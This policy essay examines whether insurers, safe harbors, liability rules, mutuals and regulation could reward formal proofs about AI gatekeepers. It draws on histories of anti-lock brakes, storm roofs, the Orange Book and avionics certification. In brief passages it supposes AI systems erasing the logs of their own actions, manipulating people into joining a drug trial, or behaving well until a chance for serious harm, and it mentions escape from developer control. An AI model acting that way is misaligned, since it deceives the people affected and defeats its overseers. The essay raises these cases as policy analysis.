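By the early 1990s, many American insurers gave a discount for anti-lock brakes, typically about 5% to 10% off part of the premium, and a few states required the discount. These brakes keep the wheels from locking, so a driver can still steer while braking hard. They had performed very well on test tracks, and insurers offered the discounts without waiting for crash data.

In 1994 the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers fund, compared claims for similar cars with and without antilock brakes. It found no difference in the frequency or cost of claims for crash damage. In 2009 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that the brakes reduced crashes by about 6% for cars but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with the brakes hit other vehicles and pedestrians less often but ran off the road more often.

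The insurers had rewarded anti-lock brakes, a real safety feature that had much less effect on claims than track tests had suggested. They could easily confirm that a car had the brakes and that the brakes worked, but they didn't know what would happen when ordinary drivers used them. AIUC's chief executive has compared its AI certificate to anti-lock brakes, but their record suggests that certified AI safeguards may also reduce claims less than tests predict.

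A proof could disappoint insurers in the same way. A gatekeeper that provably blocks payments above a client's limit may still leave the client's losses almost unchanged if fraudsters respond by sending smaller invoices. An insurer could avoid giving too large a discount by starting with a small one and adjusting it as claims come in.

### Storm-resistant roofs in Alabama

Since 2009, Alabama has required insurers to give homes that meet a storm-resistant standard a discount on the part of the premium that covers wind damage. The discount can be a third or more. The best-known standard is FORTIFIED, from a research institute that insurers fund. Its roof rules require stronger nails, securely fastened edges, and seals between the boards under the shingles, so that rain stays out even if the shingles blow off. A trained evaluator checks the work, and the owner has to renew the certificate every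 five years.

After Hurricane Sally hit the Alabama coast in September 2020, researchers at the University of Alabama compared insurance claims from more than 40,000 properties. They estimated that FORTIFIED construction reduced the number of claims by 55% to 74%, depending on the type of certificate, and the average size of a claim by 14% to 40%. More careful owners could explain some of the difference, but are unlikely to explain most of it.

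This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases that a rewarded safeguard prevents harm. It is weaker evidence that discounts persuade people to adopt one, because Alabama also offers grants of up to $10,000 for new roofs, and some coastal towns require similar construction in their building codes. Insurers gave the discount because the state ordered them to.

A sealed roof keeps rain out without the owner's attention, while the benefit of anti-lock brakes depends on how people drive. A gatekeeper also works without anyone's attention, but the dangers around it are more like those in cyber insurance than like hurricanes, because fraudsters look for another way in.

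### When insurers reduce harm

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because people may take less care when someone else pays. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout asks when insurers prevent enough accidents to outweigh it.

According to Trout, insurers have the most room to improve safety where existing incentives are worst. A company may be judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it might owe), overconfident, or too busy racing competitors. These problems are greatest for large, rare accidents that hurt outsiders, who can't take their business elsewhere as customers can. On this view, insurers could do more good by covering a DNA-synthesis company, whose mistakes might harm strangers, than the firm that sells the bill-paying agent.

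Insurers don't always try to prevent losses. They do more when they can observe what a customer does, when the danger changes slowly enough for them to learn from past losses, and when they expect to keep the benefit of prevention. In a competitive market, an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement. The table applies these conditions to the three insurance cases.

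| Condition | Cyber insurance | Anti-lock brakes | Alabama roofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer can check the safeguard | Poorly, by questionnaire | Yes, from the car's model | Yes, by inspection |
| The danger changes slowly | No, because attackers adapt | Partly, because drivers may adapt | Mostly |
| Losses show whether the safeguard works | Slowly, because many attacks go unreported | Yes, once enough cars have it | Yes, after a major storm |
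| The insurer keeps the benefit of prevention | Often not | Partly, through shared research | Partly, through shared research |

The conditions fit the results reasonably well. Cyber insurance does badly on all four, and multi-factor login had limited success because it is one of the easier safeguards to ask about. The brakes show that being able to check a safeguard isn't enough. They also show that insurers can discover a mistake within a few years if they pool their claims. The last row matters less when insurers share the cost of research, as they did for both brakes and roofs.

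Trout adds several conditions that the table leaves out. Large policies get more attention, because an inspection costs little compared with the premium. Insurers that specialize in one industry or are owned by their customers do better than general ones. Nuclear insurers, which employ their own engineers, are a leading example. Clear and strict liability also helps, because under a negligence rule an insurer can save money by helping a customer avoid blame without making anyone safer, for instance by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings out of court.

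Under negligence law, an insurer may have reason to oppose a new safeguard. Suppose an insurer covers 100 payment agents and persuades the makers of ten to verify them. If courts start to treat verification as normal practice, the makers of the other 90 become easier to sue, and the insurer pays the claims. Trout expects an insurer that dominates a market to help its customers meet the existing standard but to be less interested in raising it.

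### What a proof offers that a questionnaire doesn't

A questionnaire records what a company believes about its own systems, which may be wrong. An insurer can check a proof and the gatekeeper's logs itself, and can automate most of the checking. If a small premium leaves the insurer $10,000 a year to spend on a customer, it can't send experts to inspect a network, but it can afford the computer time to rerun a proof. Someone still has to read the specification, but customers who use the same minimum specification can share the cost. If an expert review costs $50,000 and 500 customers share it, each customer's share is $100.

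A proof may also stay useful for longer when attackers change their methods. Cyber insurers had to ask about new weaknesses every year, whereas a gatekeeper that enforces a payment limit does so against every attack that reaches it, including new ones. Attackers can still look for a way around the gatekeeper or a kind of harm that the specification omits. The insurer's yearly questions would then cover those gaps rather than the whole network.

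These advantages answer only part of Schwarcz and Wolff's case against AI insurance. They argue that insurers will find AI systems even harder to assess than computer networks, and this is still true of a model behind a gatekeeper. They make a limited exception for insurance that guarantees narrow, measurable performance, which a few insurers already sell. A proven payment limit is similarly narrow, so it could plausibly earn its own credit, while the rest of the premium would still depend on revenue and industry.

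An insurer that pays for a firm's gatekeeper can still lose the firm to a rival. The proof may even make this easier, because any other insurer can check it in minutes and offer the firm a lower price. Insurers are therefore more likely to reward proofs that companies have already paid for than to pay for new ones, unless they split the cost among themselves, as they did for research on cars and roofs.

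A proof also doesn't remove the fear of putting things in writing. A victim's lawyer could use its list of assumptions if the company let one of them fail, so a cautious insurer might prefer that the list didn't exist. A safe harbor could help by giving legal protection only to companies that state their assumptions, which would give their insurers a reason to want the list in writing.

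## What rewards have done for formal verification so far

In the 1980s, the US government tried to create a market for formally verified computer systems, but very few companies took part. Aviation regulators had more success when they let aircraft makers replace some compulsory tests with proofs. Amazon verifies important parts of its cloud software without any legal reward. In the successful cases, the company that paid for the proof could count on getting much of the benefit.

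### The A1 rating

The US Department of Defense wanted computers that people with different security clearances could share without seeing each other's secrets. It decided to grade commercial products instead of commissioning its own. Its criteria, first published in 1983 and known as the Orange Book, ran from D, the lowest grade, through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. To earn an A1, a manufacturer had to use an approved verification tool to help show that the system's specification was consistent with a mathematical model of security (MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997).

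A1 did not require a proof that the code met the specification. Officials expected to add a higher grade, A2, that would, but they never did. On one early project, highly trained specialists each verified two to six lines of code a day, and probably fewer than 200 people had that training. At that rate, verifying a system of 50,000 lines would have taken 33 to 100 person-years.

The manufacturer paid for the work and hoped to earn the money back from agencies that handled classified information. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to get an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3. Honeywell did no further formal work on the new version and aimed for B3. If the B3 system brought in $20 million and half of any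 extra revenue were profit, the higher rating would add at most $500,000 in profit. By comparison, the seL4 team later spent about $3 million on a much smaller system.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only four of them at A1. One of the A1 systems was Blacker, a set of devices for securing a military network. Its developers began work in 1984 and received the rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation.

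### Why Digital dropped the VAX kernel

Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, nearly added another A1 system. Karger, Zurko and colleagues describe its security kernel for VAX computers in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture*. The kernel divided one machine into several virtual machines and controlled what they could share. Each virtual machine ran one of Digital's ordinary operating systems, so customers could keep their existing software.

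Digital conceived the project in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full testing with outside users in late 1989. The team had not finished the formal specification, but was confident that the kernel could earn an A1 rating. Digital canceled the project in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, told MacKenzie and Pottinger that there was "not a sufficient market" and that the kernel would have been unprofitable. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential buyers.

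By then the kernel's hardware was slower and more expensive than newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers, and potential users complained. Many customers had also moved from shared computers to individual workstations, where a kernel that kept users apart was less useful. Digital planned to fix these problems but didn't expect sales to repay the cost.

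The government also weakened the reward it offered. Export controls on systems rated B3 or A1 would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. Agencies asked for strong security in their requests for proposals, then waived or relaxed the requirement when the available products were expensive and out of date. Low sales raised the price per copy, which discouraged buyers further.

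Civilian buyers had little use for what A1 certified. The Orange Book's model dealt mainly with keeping secrets, while banks cared more about preventing unauthorized changes to their records. Experts disputed the model even for secrecy. The computer scientist John McLean described an imaginary system that satisfied the model's basic theorem even though it lowered every file and user to the lowest security level whenever anyone made a request.

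### A purchasing rule and a successor scheme

The government did better with a less demanding grade. A 1987 policy required agencies that processed national security information to use systems rated C2, which involved no formal methods. Manufacturers had completed 12 C2 evaluations by 1990 and another 20 by 1998. Lipner notes that some were repeat evaluations of the same product, but thinks the policy worked. Manufacturers could adapt their standard products to reach C2, and agencies that followed the policy couldn't easily buy lower-rated systems.

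Even at C2, companies couldn't be sure what rating their spending would earn. A 1982 draft of the criteria listed IBM's access-control product RACF as an example of a likely C2 system. Two years later, evaluators rated it C1, apparently because it didn't guarantee that new files were free of data from deleted ones. The final Orange Book contained no examples of qualifying products, and manufacturers often disagreed with evaluators about what its wording required. Published minimum specifications would help an IVO avoid some of these disputes.

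The international Common Criteria replaced the Orange Book around 1999. Only a handful of the thousands of certified products have reached the highest level, EAL7, which calls for a formally verified design. These products tend to be small. Arbit sells one that lets data pass between two networks in only one direction. Another, ProvenRun's ProvenCore, is a secure operating system for embedded devices, such as those in cars and industrial equipment.

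In the United States, the value of a high rating has fallen further. The American branch of the scheme concluded in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems weren't worth their cost, and limited them to narrow tests of particular features. According to Lipner, evaluated products were no safer from attack than others. Since so few of them had a formally verified design, this is stronger evidence about evaluation in general than about proofs.

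### Proofs instead of tests in aviation

An aircraft maker can't sell an airliner until regulators certify it, including its software. The usual standard, DO-178, requires extensive evidence that the software meets its requirements. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development work. A proof that replaces some of the testing therefore saves the company money.

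Before 2011, companies found it hard to get credit for such proofs. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) quotes a complaint that there were no objective criteria for evaluating a formal methods project. Airbus had been replacing some tests with proofs, but it had to negotiate this with the certification authorities. DO-333, a supplement to the revised standard DO-178C, then set out what a company has to show to get credit.

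Under DO-333, a proof can replace tests that check whether the code does what its detailed requirements say, including with abnormal inputs. Companies that rely on tests must also measure how much of the code the tests exercised. With proofs, they do four other things instead:

1. They show that they have proved every requirement and justified every assumption.
2. They check that the requirements specify an output for every possible input.
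3. They check that the code has no unintended connections between inputs and outputs.
4. They look for code that doesn't correspond to any requirement.

Airbus proves C functions one at a time. An engineer writes each function's requirements in logic, and a tool tries to prove that the code meets them. Airbus still tests how the parts work together and with the hardware. Moy and Ledinot, whose co-authors include an Airbus engineer, say proving each function takes less effort overall than testing it, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs when the software changes. They don't give a figure.

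At the business-jet maker Dassault, where Ledinot works, engineers used to spend about a person-month on each release, checking by hand that unusual inputs couldn't break the flight-control software. Setting up an automated proof also takes about a person-month, so it saves nothing on a single release but would save about nine person-months over ten similar ones. Dassault's proofs were still experimental and replaced manual analysis, not tests.

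Airbus later built a development process around proofs and aimed to cut the cost of design and function-level verification by 75%. Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues wrote in *Formalise to automate* (2018) that Airbus had not reached this target. They were confident of a 50% gain in productivity but had no firm measurements. Airbus still found the savings convincing enough to make the process mandatory for new avionics software that it develops itself. *Industrial use of a safe and efficient formal method based software engineering* (Brahmi, Carolus and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 60 developers had used the process on three products. They had proved 98.5% of 3,315 C functions and tested the rest, and 2.3% of the functions needed a person to help finish a proof. New developers had 12 days of training.

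Even under clear rules, some rewards arrived slowly. A proof about C code doesn't cover mistakes the compiler might make when translating it for the aircraft's computer. CompCert, a verified compiler, largely rules out such mistakes. But the first certification credit for using it came only in early 2026, for a computer on ATR's regional aircraft (Aerospace Innovations, *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, 2026). The qualification took "a huge effort", according to CompCert's website.

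DO-333 works as a reward because certification is compulsory. Airbus doesn't have to persuade airlines to pay more for formally verified software, and it benefits even if nobody ever sues. Most AI developers and deployers have no compulsory tests of this kind that a proof could replace.

### Companies that verify without a legal reward

Amazon Web Services, which rents computing and storage to other businesses, has used formal methods since 2011. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath et al., 2015) describes how engineers wrote precise models of their designs and had a tool check every state the models could reach. In DynamoDB, a database service, the tool found a flaw that could have lost customers' data. Reviews and tests had missed the flaw, which took at least 35 steps to trigger. Engineers learned the method in two or three weeks. Like the A1 rating, the method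 checked designs rather than code.

Amazon has since verified code as well. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (Chakarov et al., 2024) describes how engineers spent four years rebuilding the program that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud. The program makes about a billion of these decisions a second. They wrote the new version in Dafny and proved that it met its specification, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. Engineers would normally hesitate to change such a program, because one mistake could lock out customers or expose their data. A proof lets them make it faster with much less risk.

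Amazon doesn't need a safe harbor or an insurer to make formal verification worthwhile. It runs the software itself, so it saves on computing and avoids failures that could drive away customers. It can also spread the cost over an enormous number of requests. The firm that sells the bill-paying agent has far fewer customers to spread the cost over, and its clients bear half the losses.

Chip makers have a similar reason to verify, because they can't easily repair a chip after selling it. In 1994, a flaw in the Pentium's division circuit cost Intel $475 million. According to *Lessons from 20 Years of Industrial Formal Methods*, companies building safety- or security-critical systems often use formal methods without publishing that work, so voluntary adoption may be wider than it looks.

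A committed buyer can also create demand. The Paris transit operator RATP promoted the B method, in which engineers develop a program from its specification in small steps and prove each step correct. Alstom and Siemens, which together once held about 80% of the world metro market, both adopted it for software that drives trains automatically. They reuse verified models from one metro system to the next, which spreads the cost. RATP had the expertise to judge what it was buying and kept supporting the method, whereas American agencies often waived their own security requirements.

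### Proposals for software liability

Since 2023, American policymakers have discussed rewarding secure software development with a safe harbor from liability, which could apply to almost any software company. The Biden administration's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) proposed making companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software, and preventing those with market power from disclaiming this liability by contract. The safe harbor would protect companies that develop and maintain their software securely, and would draw on practices such as those in NIST's Secure Software Development Framework.

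Like Aguirre's plan, the liability proposal would pair higher liability with a safe harbor. But it doesn't mention formal methods, and says only that the safe harbor should change over time to include new tools. A company could follow NIST's practices by reviewing and testing its code, and would then get the same protection as one that had also proved its code correct.

The legal scholar Jim Dempsey developed the idea in *Standards for Software Liability* (2024). Under his plan, companies would be liable for specific, well-known flaws in their products. For flaws that are harder to detect, a company could escape liability by showing that it had followed good development practices. Here too, a proof would earn extra protection only if the rules listed it as one of those practices.

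The White House report *Back to the Building Blocks* (2024) recommended building formal checks into programmers' everyday tools and using verified components in important places. It acknowledged that few companies use formal methods, but it offered no legal reward for using them.

The Biden administration left office in January 2025 without sending Congress a liability bill, and no federal safe harbor of this kind has become law. The Trump administration has also reduced the pressure that government purchasing puts on suppliers. In June 2025 it canceled plans for stricter checks on whether federal software suppliers follow secure practices. In January 2026 it dropped the general requirement that suppliers attest to following them, and let each agency decide whether to require it.

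### What the successful cases had in common

The table compares the main cases.

| Case | Who paid | Expected reward | How certain was it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 rating | Mostly manufacturers | Sales to agencies with secrets to protect | Low | Four evaluations in 15 years |
| DO-333 | Aircraft makers | Fewer compulsory tests | High once regulators accepted the method | Mandatory for Airbus's new in-house avionics software |
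| Amazon | Amazon | Faster software and fewer failures | Fairly high | Continued use since 2011 |
| Federal software safe harbor | Software companies | Less liability | Unknown | Not enacted |

The size of the reward matters only in relation to the cost of the proof. Honeywell's extra 5% was too little in the 1980s, but AI might change that by making proofs cheaper. If AI cut the cost of a $3 million proof to $150,000, the $500,000 reward in the earlier example would more than cover it. This assumes, optimistically, that the cost of the specification would fall by the same proportion.

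AI makes the biggest difference to speed. Digital spent eight years getting its kernel to outside users, and by then its customers wanted something else. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's AI-assisted proof took only months, and a typical update took less than an hour. A company that can do this for a commercial product can offer a version that is both verified and up to date. But an evaluation like Blacker's, which took five years, would not shorten as much, because people would still have to judge the specification and the assumptions.

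AI does much less to make a reward certain. A proof checker can settle whether a program has the stated property, but the dispute over RACF was about what the criteria required. Regulators and companies spent years negotiating the written rules in DO-333, which reduced that kind of uncertainty. An AI company considering a safe harbor would face the same uncertainty until an IVO had published its specifications and courts had decided a few cases.

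AI also doesn't make the benefit of verification much easier for buyers to see. RATP's engineers could judge a proof, and Amazon's can measure how fast their own software runs. A small business choosing a payment agent can do neither. Cheaper proofs might even make its choice harder, because more vendors would claim their products were verified, including some who had proved very little about them.

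## Catastrophic and untraceable harm, and what a requirement would add

Safe harbors and premium credits are worth little if the harm far exceeds what the company could pay, or if nobody can tell which company caused it. People who want the law to require safety proofs worry mainly about such harm.

### Harm larger than the company

Suppose an AI developer worth $50 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company would be judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay the full damages. It can't lose more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $50 million a year, even if courts hold it liable for every dollar.

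A proof that halved the risk would save society $500 million a year and the company $25 million. If the proof cost $100 million a year, the company wouldn't buy it, even though society would save five times that amount. A safe harbor could excuse the company from the other $25 million it expects to pay, but the proof would still cost the company $50 million more than it saved. Strict liability, which provided most of the incentive in the bill-paying example, adds nothing here because the calculation already assumes that the company is liable for all the harm.

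Companies have even less financial incentive to produce proofs that limit the size of an accident. Suppose a gatekeeper leaves the accident as likely as before but limits the damage to $100 billion. Society gains $900 million a year, but the company gains nothing because it loses its $50 billion either way.

The same thing happens on a small scale in the example of the attack on 100 clients' accounts. Gatekeepers cut the worst-case loss from $200 million to $10 million, but a firm worth $5 million would go bankrupt either way. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem among companies that sell AI legal services, many of them young and short of money.

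Policy limits similarly shrink premium credits, since an insurer doesn't pay for harm above the limit. If the $50 billion developer had $300 million of cover, about what OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, its insurer would expect to pay $300,000 a year for the catastrophe and charge $500,000, keeping 40% for expenses and profit. Halving the risk would save the developer $250,000. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover one company for at most about $20 billion. On a policy that large, the saving would still be only about $17 million. The developer also has little reason to buy such a policy, because it would pay the premium every year and still lose everything in the catastrophe.

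Trout found in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion, while many startups probably couldn't. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, and both have grown a great deal since. But $1 trillion, 50 times as much, would threaten even the largest companies.

Trout also doubts that a shortage of money is the main problem. Trout guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident, because the leaders of these companies seem to believe that whoever wins the race to build advanced AI will decide humanity's future. This is an intuition rather than evidence, but if it is right, the leading developers would be hard to persuade even with a generous financial reward.

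### Harm that nobody can trace

Omohundro expects liability to fail for much more powerful AI because victims won't know whom to sue. People have downloaded Meta's Llama models more than a billion times, and anyone can retrain a copy on ordinary consumer hardware. A criminal could use such a copy to attack a company anonymously or to frame someone else. A very capable system might also break into the computers that record its actions and erase the evidence.

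The argument about copied models is strong, but it applies mostly to people who would never ask for a safe harbor. Even if the model inside the product is a free download, the firm that sells the bill-paying agent still has contracts with its clients, and a scalded tenant can still find out who runs the boilers. A criminal with a copied model would also ignore a legal requirement, so untraceable copies aren't in themselves a reason to require safety proofs from deployers instead of rewarding deployers who provide them.

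Erased evidence is a bigger problem for identifiable companies. A client whose money is missing must show that the agent sent it, and the firm must show that its verified gatekeeper was running. Both need a log that neither the agent nor the firm can alter.

An identifiable company can also cause harm that victims can't trace. If a DNA-synthesis company fills a dangerous order, people who catch the resulting disease may never learn where the DNA came from. If they could trace it only one time in five, the company would expect to pay a fifth as much, and a safe harbor would be worth a fifth as much to it. Some harm is too indirect for any lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a developer that publishes information about its system, which helps competitors catch up and pushes leading labs to release products carelessly.

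Omohundro's first remedy is to track where AI systems come from. Cloud providers would store a cryptographic hash of each model and its output in a signed record. Social media sites, email providers and drone makers would refuse anything without such a record. This would make lawsuits possible again, but only where companies did the checks.

The second remedy is to put gatekeepers at the places where AI systems act on the world. A bank could run one that checks every payment request, whichever AI system sent it. The bank is easy to identify even if the attacker isn't, so both rewards and requirements can apply to it. The same is true of a DNA-synthesis company or a power station. Verifying these targets seems more promising than verifying every copy of every model.

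Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, concludes that the state should rely on liability as far as possible and use a tax only to make up for the suits that victims don't bring. If victims could trace one-fifth of the harm to the DNA-synthesis company, it would pay a tax equal to the other four-fifths of the expected harm. A proof that halved the risk would halve the tax. This reward wouldn't depend on courts or insurers, but the state would have to estimate the expected harm, which it doesn't need to do under liability.

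### Charging companies for catastrophes that nearly happened

Weil would have companies pay for the risk of some catastrophes that didn't happen. In one example, an AI system that runs a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The court would award these victims ordinary damages, and would add punitive damages because the deception showed that the company had risked something far worse.

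Suppose the $50 billion developer has about one near miss a year, and 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe. It couldn't pay $950 billion of the $1 trillion in harm from a catastrophe, so each near miss should cost it one-thousandth of that unpaid amount, or $950 million. If the proof halves the rate of both near misses and catastrophes, it is worth $500 million a year to the developer, which is also its value to society.

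If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the damages for each should be $95 billion, but the company has only $50 billion. The proof would then be worth $275 million a year, still enough to justify its cost. For harm much greater than $1 trillion, however, damages for ten near misses would restore only a small part of the missing incentive. Weil accepts that punitive damages are unlikely to work for the most extreme risks if near misses are this rare.

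Near misses could be rare because a system that understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to do something much more serious, as Weil points out. A gatekeeper that stopped small thefts but not a major attack could also hide the danger by accident, because the company would have fewer near misses and pay less in punitive damages while remaining almost as dangerous. To set those damages, courts would have to estimate the size of a disaster that never occurred. And a safe harbor that ruled out punitive damages, as the SAFETY Act does, would cancel the scheme for verified companies.

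### Compulsory insurance

Another approach is to require companies to buy insurance, so that they pay for part of the risk every year while they still have money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) cites an article headlined "Force AI firms to buy nuclear-style insurance, says Yoshua Bengio"; Bengio is one of the pioneers of modern AI. Trout cites a 2019 study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes when companies would be unable to pay the damages they owe.

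If the insurer believed that the proof halved the risk, compulsory cover of $20 billion would raise the proof's value to the developer from $25 million to about $42 million. The proof would pay for itself only if the cover reached $90 billion, more than four times what Trout thinks insurers could provide.

An insurance requirement suits small companies better. Suppose the bill-paying firm had to insure its worst-case loss, which has a 1% chance of happening each year. That loss is $200 million without a gatekeeper and $10 million with one. The premium would be about $3.3 million without the gatekeeper and $167,000 with it, so the $250,000 gatekeeper would easily pay for itself. When the firm had no insurance, the same limit on losses was worth nothing to it. Weil notes that regulators would have to estimate the most harm a system could do before setting the amount of cover, and a proven limit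 on losses would make that much easier.

Trout recommends a narrow rule for frontier developers. It would cover only catastrophic risks, apply to a few large developers and stop them from relying entirely on their own captive insurers. Trout thinks a specialized insurer, preferably one that the developers own together, would do the most to reduce harm. An earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), proposed compulsory insurance alongside strict but limited liability for the developer alone.

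Catastrophe bonds could supply some of the money. Investors pay in advance and lose some or all of their money if a defined catastrophe occurs, so victims don't depend on the developer staying solvent. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to carry a minimum amount of this cover as a condition of their license.

Such cover is expensive because investors must put up the full amount. If they wanted an extra 3% a year for the risk, $1 billion of cover would cost $30 million a year, although the expected loss at odds of one in a thousand is only $1 million. A proof that halved the risk would cut the expected loss by $500,000, a small part of the price. Catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

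### Mutuals and the nuclear model

AIUC, which would benefit from greater demand for insurance, led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and several insurers. According to the report, private insurers will struggle to cover catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars and will be unable to cover much larger ones. It suggests that frontier developers insure each other through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Nuclear power companies have one, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which also helps the industry police itself.

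Suppose the developer belongs to a mutual with five rivals, each also worth $50 billion, and all of them pledge everything they have. The rivals would then add $250 billion to what the developer could pay in claims. If the mutual charged for this cover at cost, the proof would be worth $150 million a year to the developer, enough to justify buying it. But one catastrophe would bankrupt the whole industry, so no board is likely to agree. If the rivals pledged $10 billion each, the proof would be worth only $50 million a year.

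A mutual insurer could avoid this problem by making the proof a condition of membership. Members would have a reason to insist on it, since they would pay for each other's accidents and one disaster could turn the public against all of them. They might be reluctant to show rivals their systems, but a certificate that hides private data could help.

Under the Price-Anderson Act, a 1957 US law, ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage from a nuclear accident, the industry collectively covers about another $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Trout and colleagues think something similar might work for AI, and CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop of this kind.

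Copying the nuclear law exactly would weaken the developer's incentive. If its liability stopped at $13.5 billion, it would expect to pay at most $13.5 million a year instead of $50 million, and the proof would be worth less than $7 million. The government could fix this by charging for the layer it covers. If the charge equaled the layer's expected cost, the developer would pay about $987 million a year, and the proof would again be worth about $500 million. But the government would have to know the risk, and the developer would have to pay almost $1 billion a year.

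| Arrangement | Yearly value of the proof to the developer | Worth buying at $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $25 million | No |
| Compulsory insurance of $20 billion | $42 million | No |
| Mutual with everything pledged | $150 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages, ten near misses per catastrophe | $275 million | Yes |
| Price-Anderson layers, government layer free | Under $7 million | No |
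| Price-Anderson layers, government layer priced at cost | About $500 million | Yes |

All three arrangements that make the proof worthwhile depend on someone reliably pricing a disaster that has never happened. Trout and colleagues suggest that the government could instead ask for safety measures in return for its backstop. They contrast the nuclear law with the federal backstop for terrorism insurance after 2001, which was a plain subsidy and seems to have made people less careful.

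Weil objects to any limit on AI developers' liability. A limit makes sense if liability is meant to compensate victims, but not if it is meant to prevent catastrophes. Weil also thinks the limits worked for nuclear power only alongside strict regulation, and that the two together almost entirely stifled the industry. Trout and colleagues, however, credit the Price-Anderson Act with helping the industry grow. Either way, the nuclear precedent doesn't show that layered insurance alone can keep people safe, because nuclear operators also had to follow safety rules.

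### Four tests for choosing between liability and regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four factors for deciding whether lawsuits or safety rules will control a risk better: whether companies or regulators know more about the risk, whether companies could pay for the harm, whether victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability does fairly well on these tests for the firm that sells the bill-paying agent. The firm knows its product better than a regulator would and can pay for ordinary mistakes. Its clients know whom to sue, though they may not bother over small losses. Courts also cost nothing when no one has a dispute, while a regulator would have to inspect every such firm.

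After a catastrophe, the company responsible couldn't pay for all the harm, and many victims couldn't sue. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lost lives and property made up about $56 billion. Most of the rest came from frightened people changing how they spent their money, and no court would compensate a hotel for bookings lost that way. Regulation is also cheaper to run for catastrophic risks, because only a few companies build the most capable models.

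Regulators' greatest weakness is usually a lack of knowledge. Developers know their own models best, which Weil considers a strong argument for liability. But governments know more about some of the most serious dangers, such as biological and nuclear weapons. Trout and colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private evaluator could run.

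Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also compares the two systems mathematically, assuming that regulators don't know enough about each company's risk and that companies escape some lawsuits and can't always pay. He finds that using both systems is generally better than using either alone. A rule can set a minimum for companies that have little to lose from lawsuits, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to do more than the rule requires.

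The main advantage of a requirement is that a regulator can enforce it before an accident, while the company still has a business to lose. The $50 billion developer won't spend $100 million on a proof to save $25 million in expected damages, but it would probably spend that much to keep its main product on the market.

### Which property to require

A regulator that requires a proof must also decide what companies have to prove. Weil thinks no set of rules short of a global ban on models above some level of capability could ensure that frontier AI is safe. Requiring proof that a frontier model is safe would amount to such a ban for now, because no one can produce the proof.

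A narrower requirement could miss the danger. If a regulator had told the exchange Balancer to prove the two properties that Certora verified, Balancer would have complied and attackers could still have drained it. A legal requirement would also make every company repeat such a mistake at once. If 1,000 deployers each had to spend $250,000 a year on an irrelevant proof, they would waste $250 million a year.

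Safe harbors have the same difficulty, since someone must decide which proofs qualify. Companies can decline a badly designed safe harbor if it costs too much, which they can't do with a requirement, but only the safe harbor deprives victims of compensation. Plain liability doesn't require the government to choose a property, but it works worst for catastrophes.

### Strict liability with an exit

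Aguirre's plan would exempt provably safe systems from strict liability, which can be a strong incentive for a company that can pay for the harm it does. But for the $50 billion developer, the difference between full liability and none is $50 million a year, so the exemption is worth at most that much. Victims of the catastrophe would receive at most five cents on the dollar under strict liability, and possibly nothing if the developer had used the exemption.

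Compulsory insurance or a priced government backstop would make the exit more valuable. But it would be better to keep verified companies strictly liable for catastrophes and charge them a lower premium for having a proof, so that their insurers would still have a reason to check it.

### Compulsory audits

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers. The law, Senate Bill 315, applies to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From 2028, each must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI system helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more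 than $1 billion of property damage.

Every year, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which includes following its own published plan, and examines the developer's internal controls. The auditor does not assess whether the model is safe. It would have to check for verified gatekeepers only if the developer's plan promised them, so the law could encourage companies to promise less.

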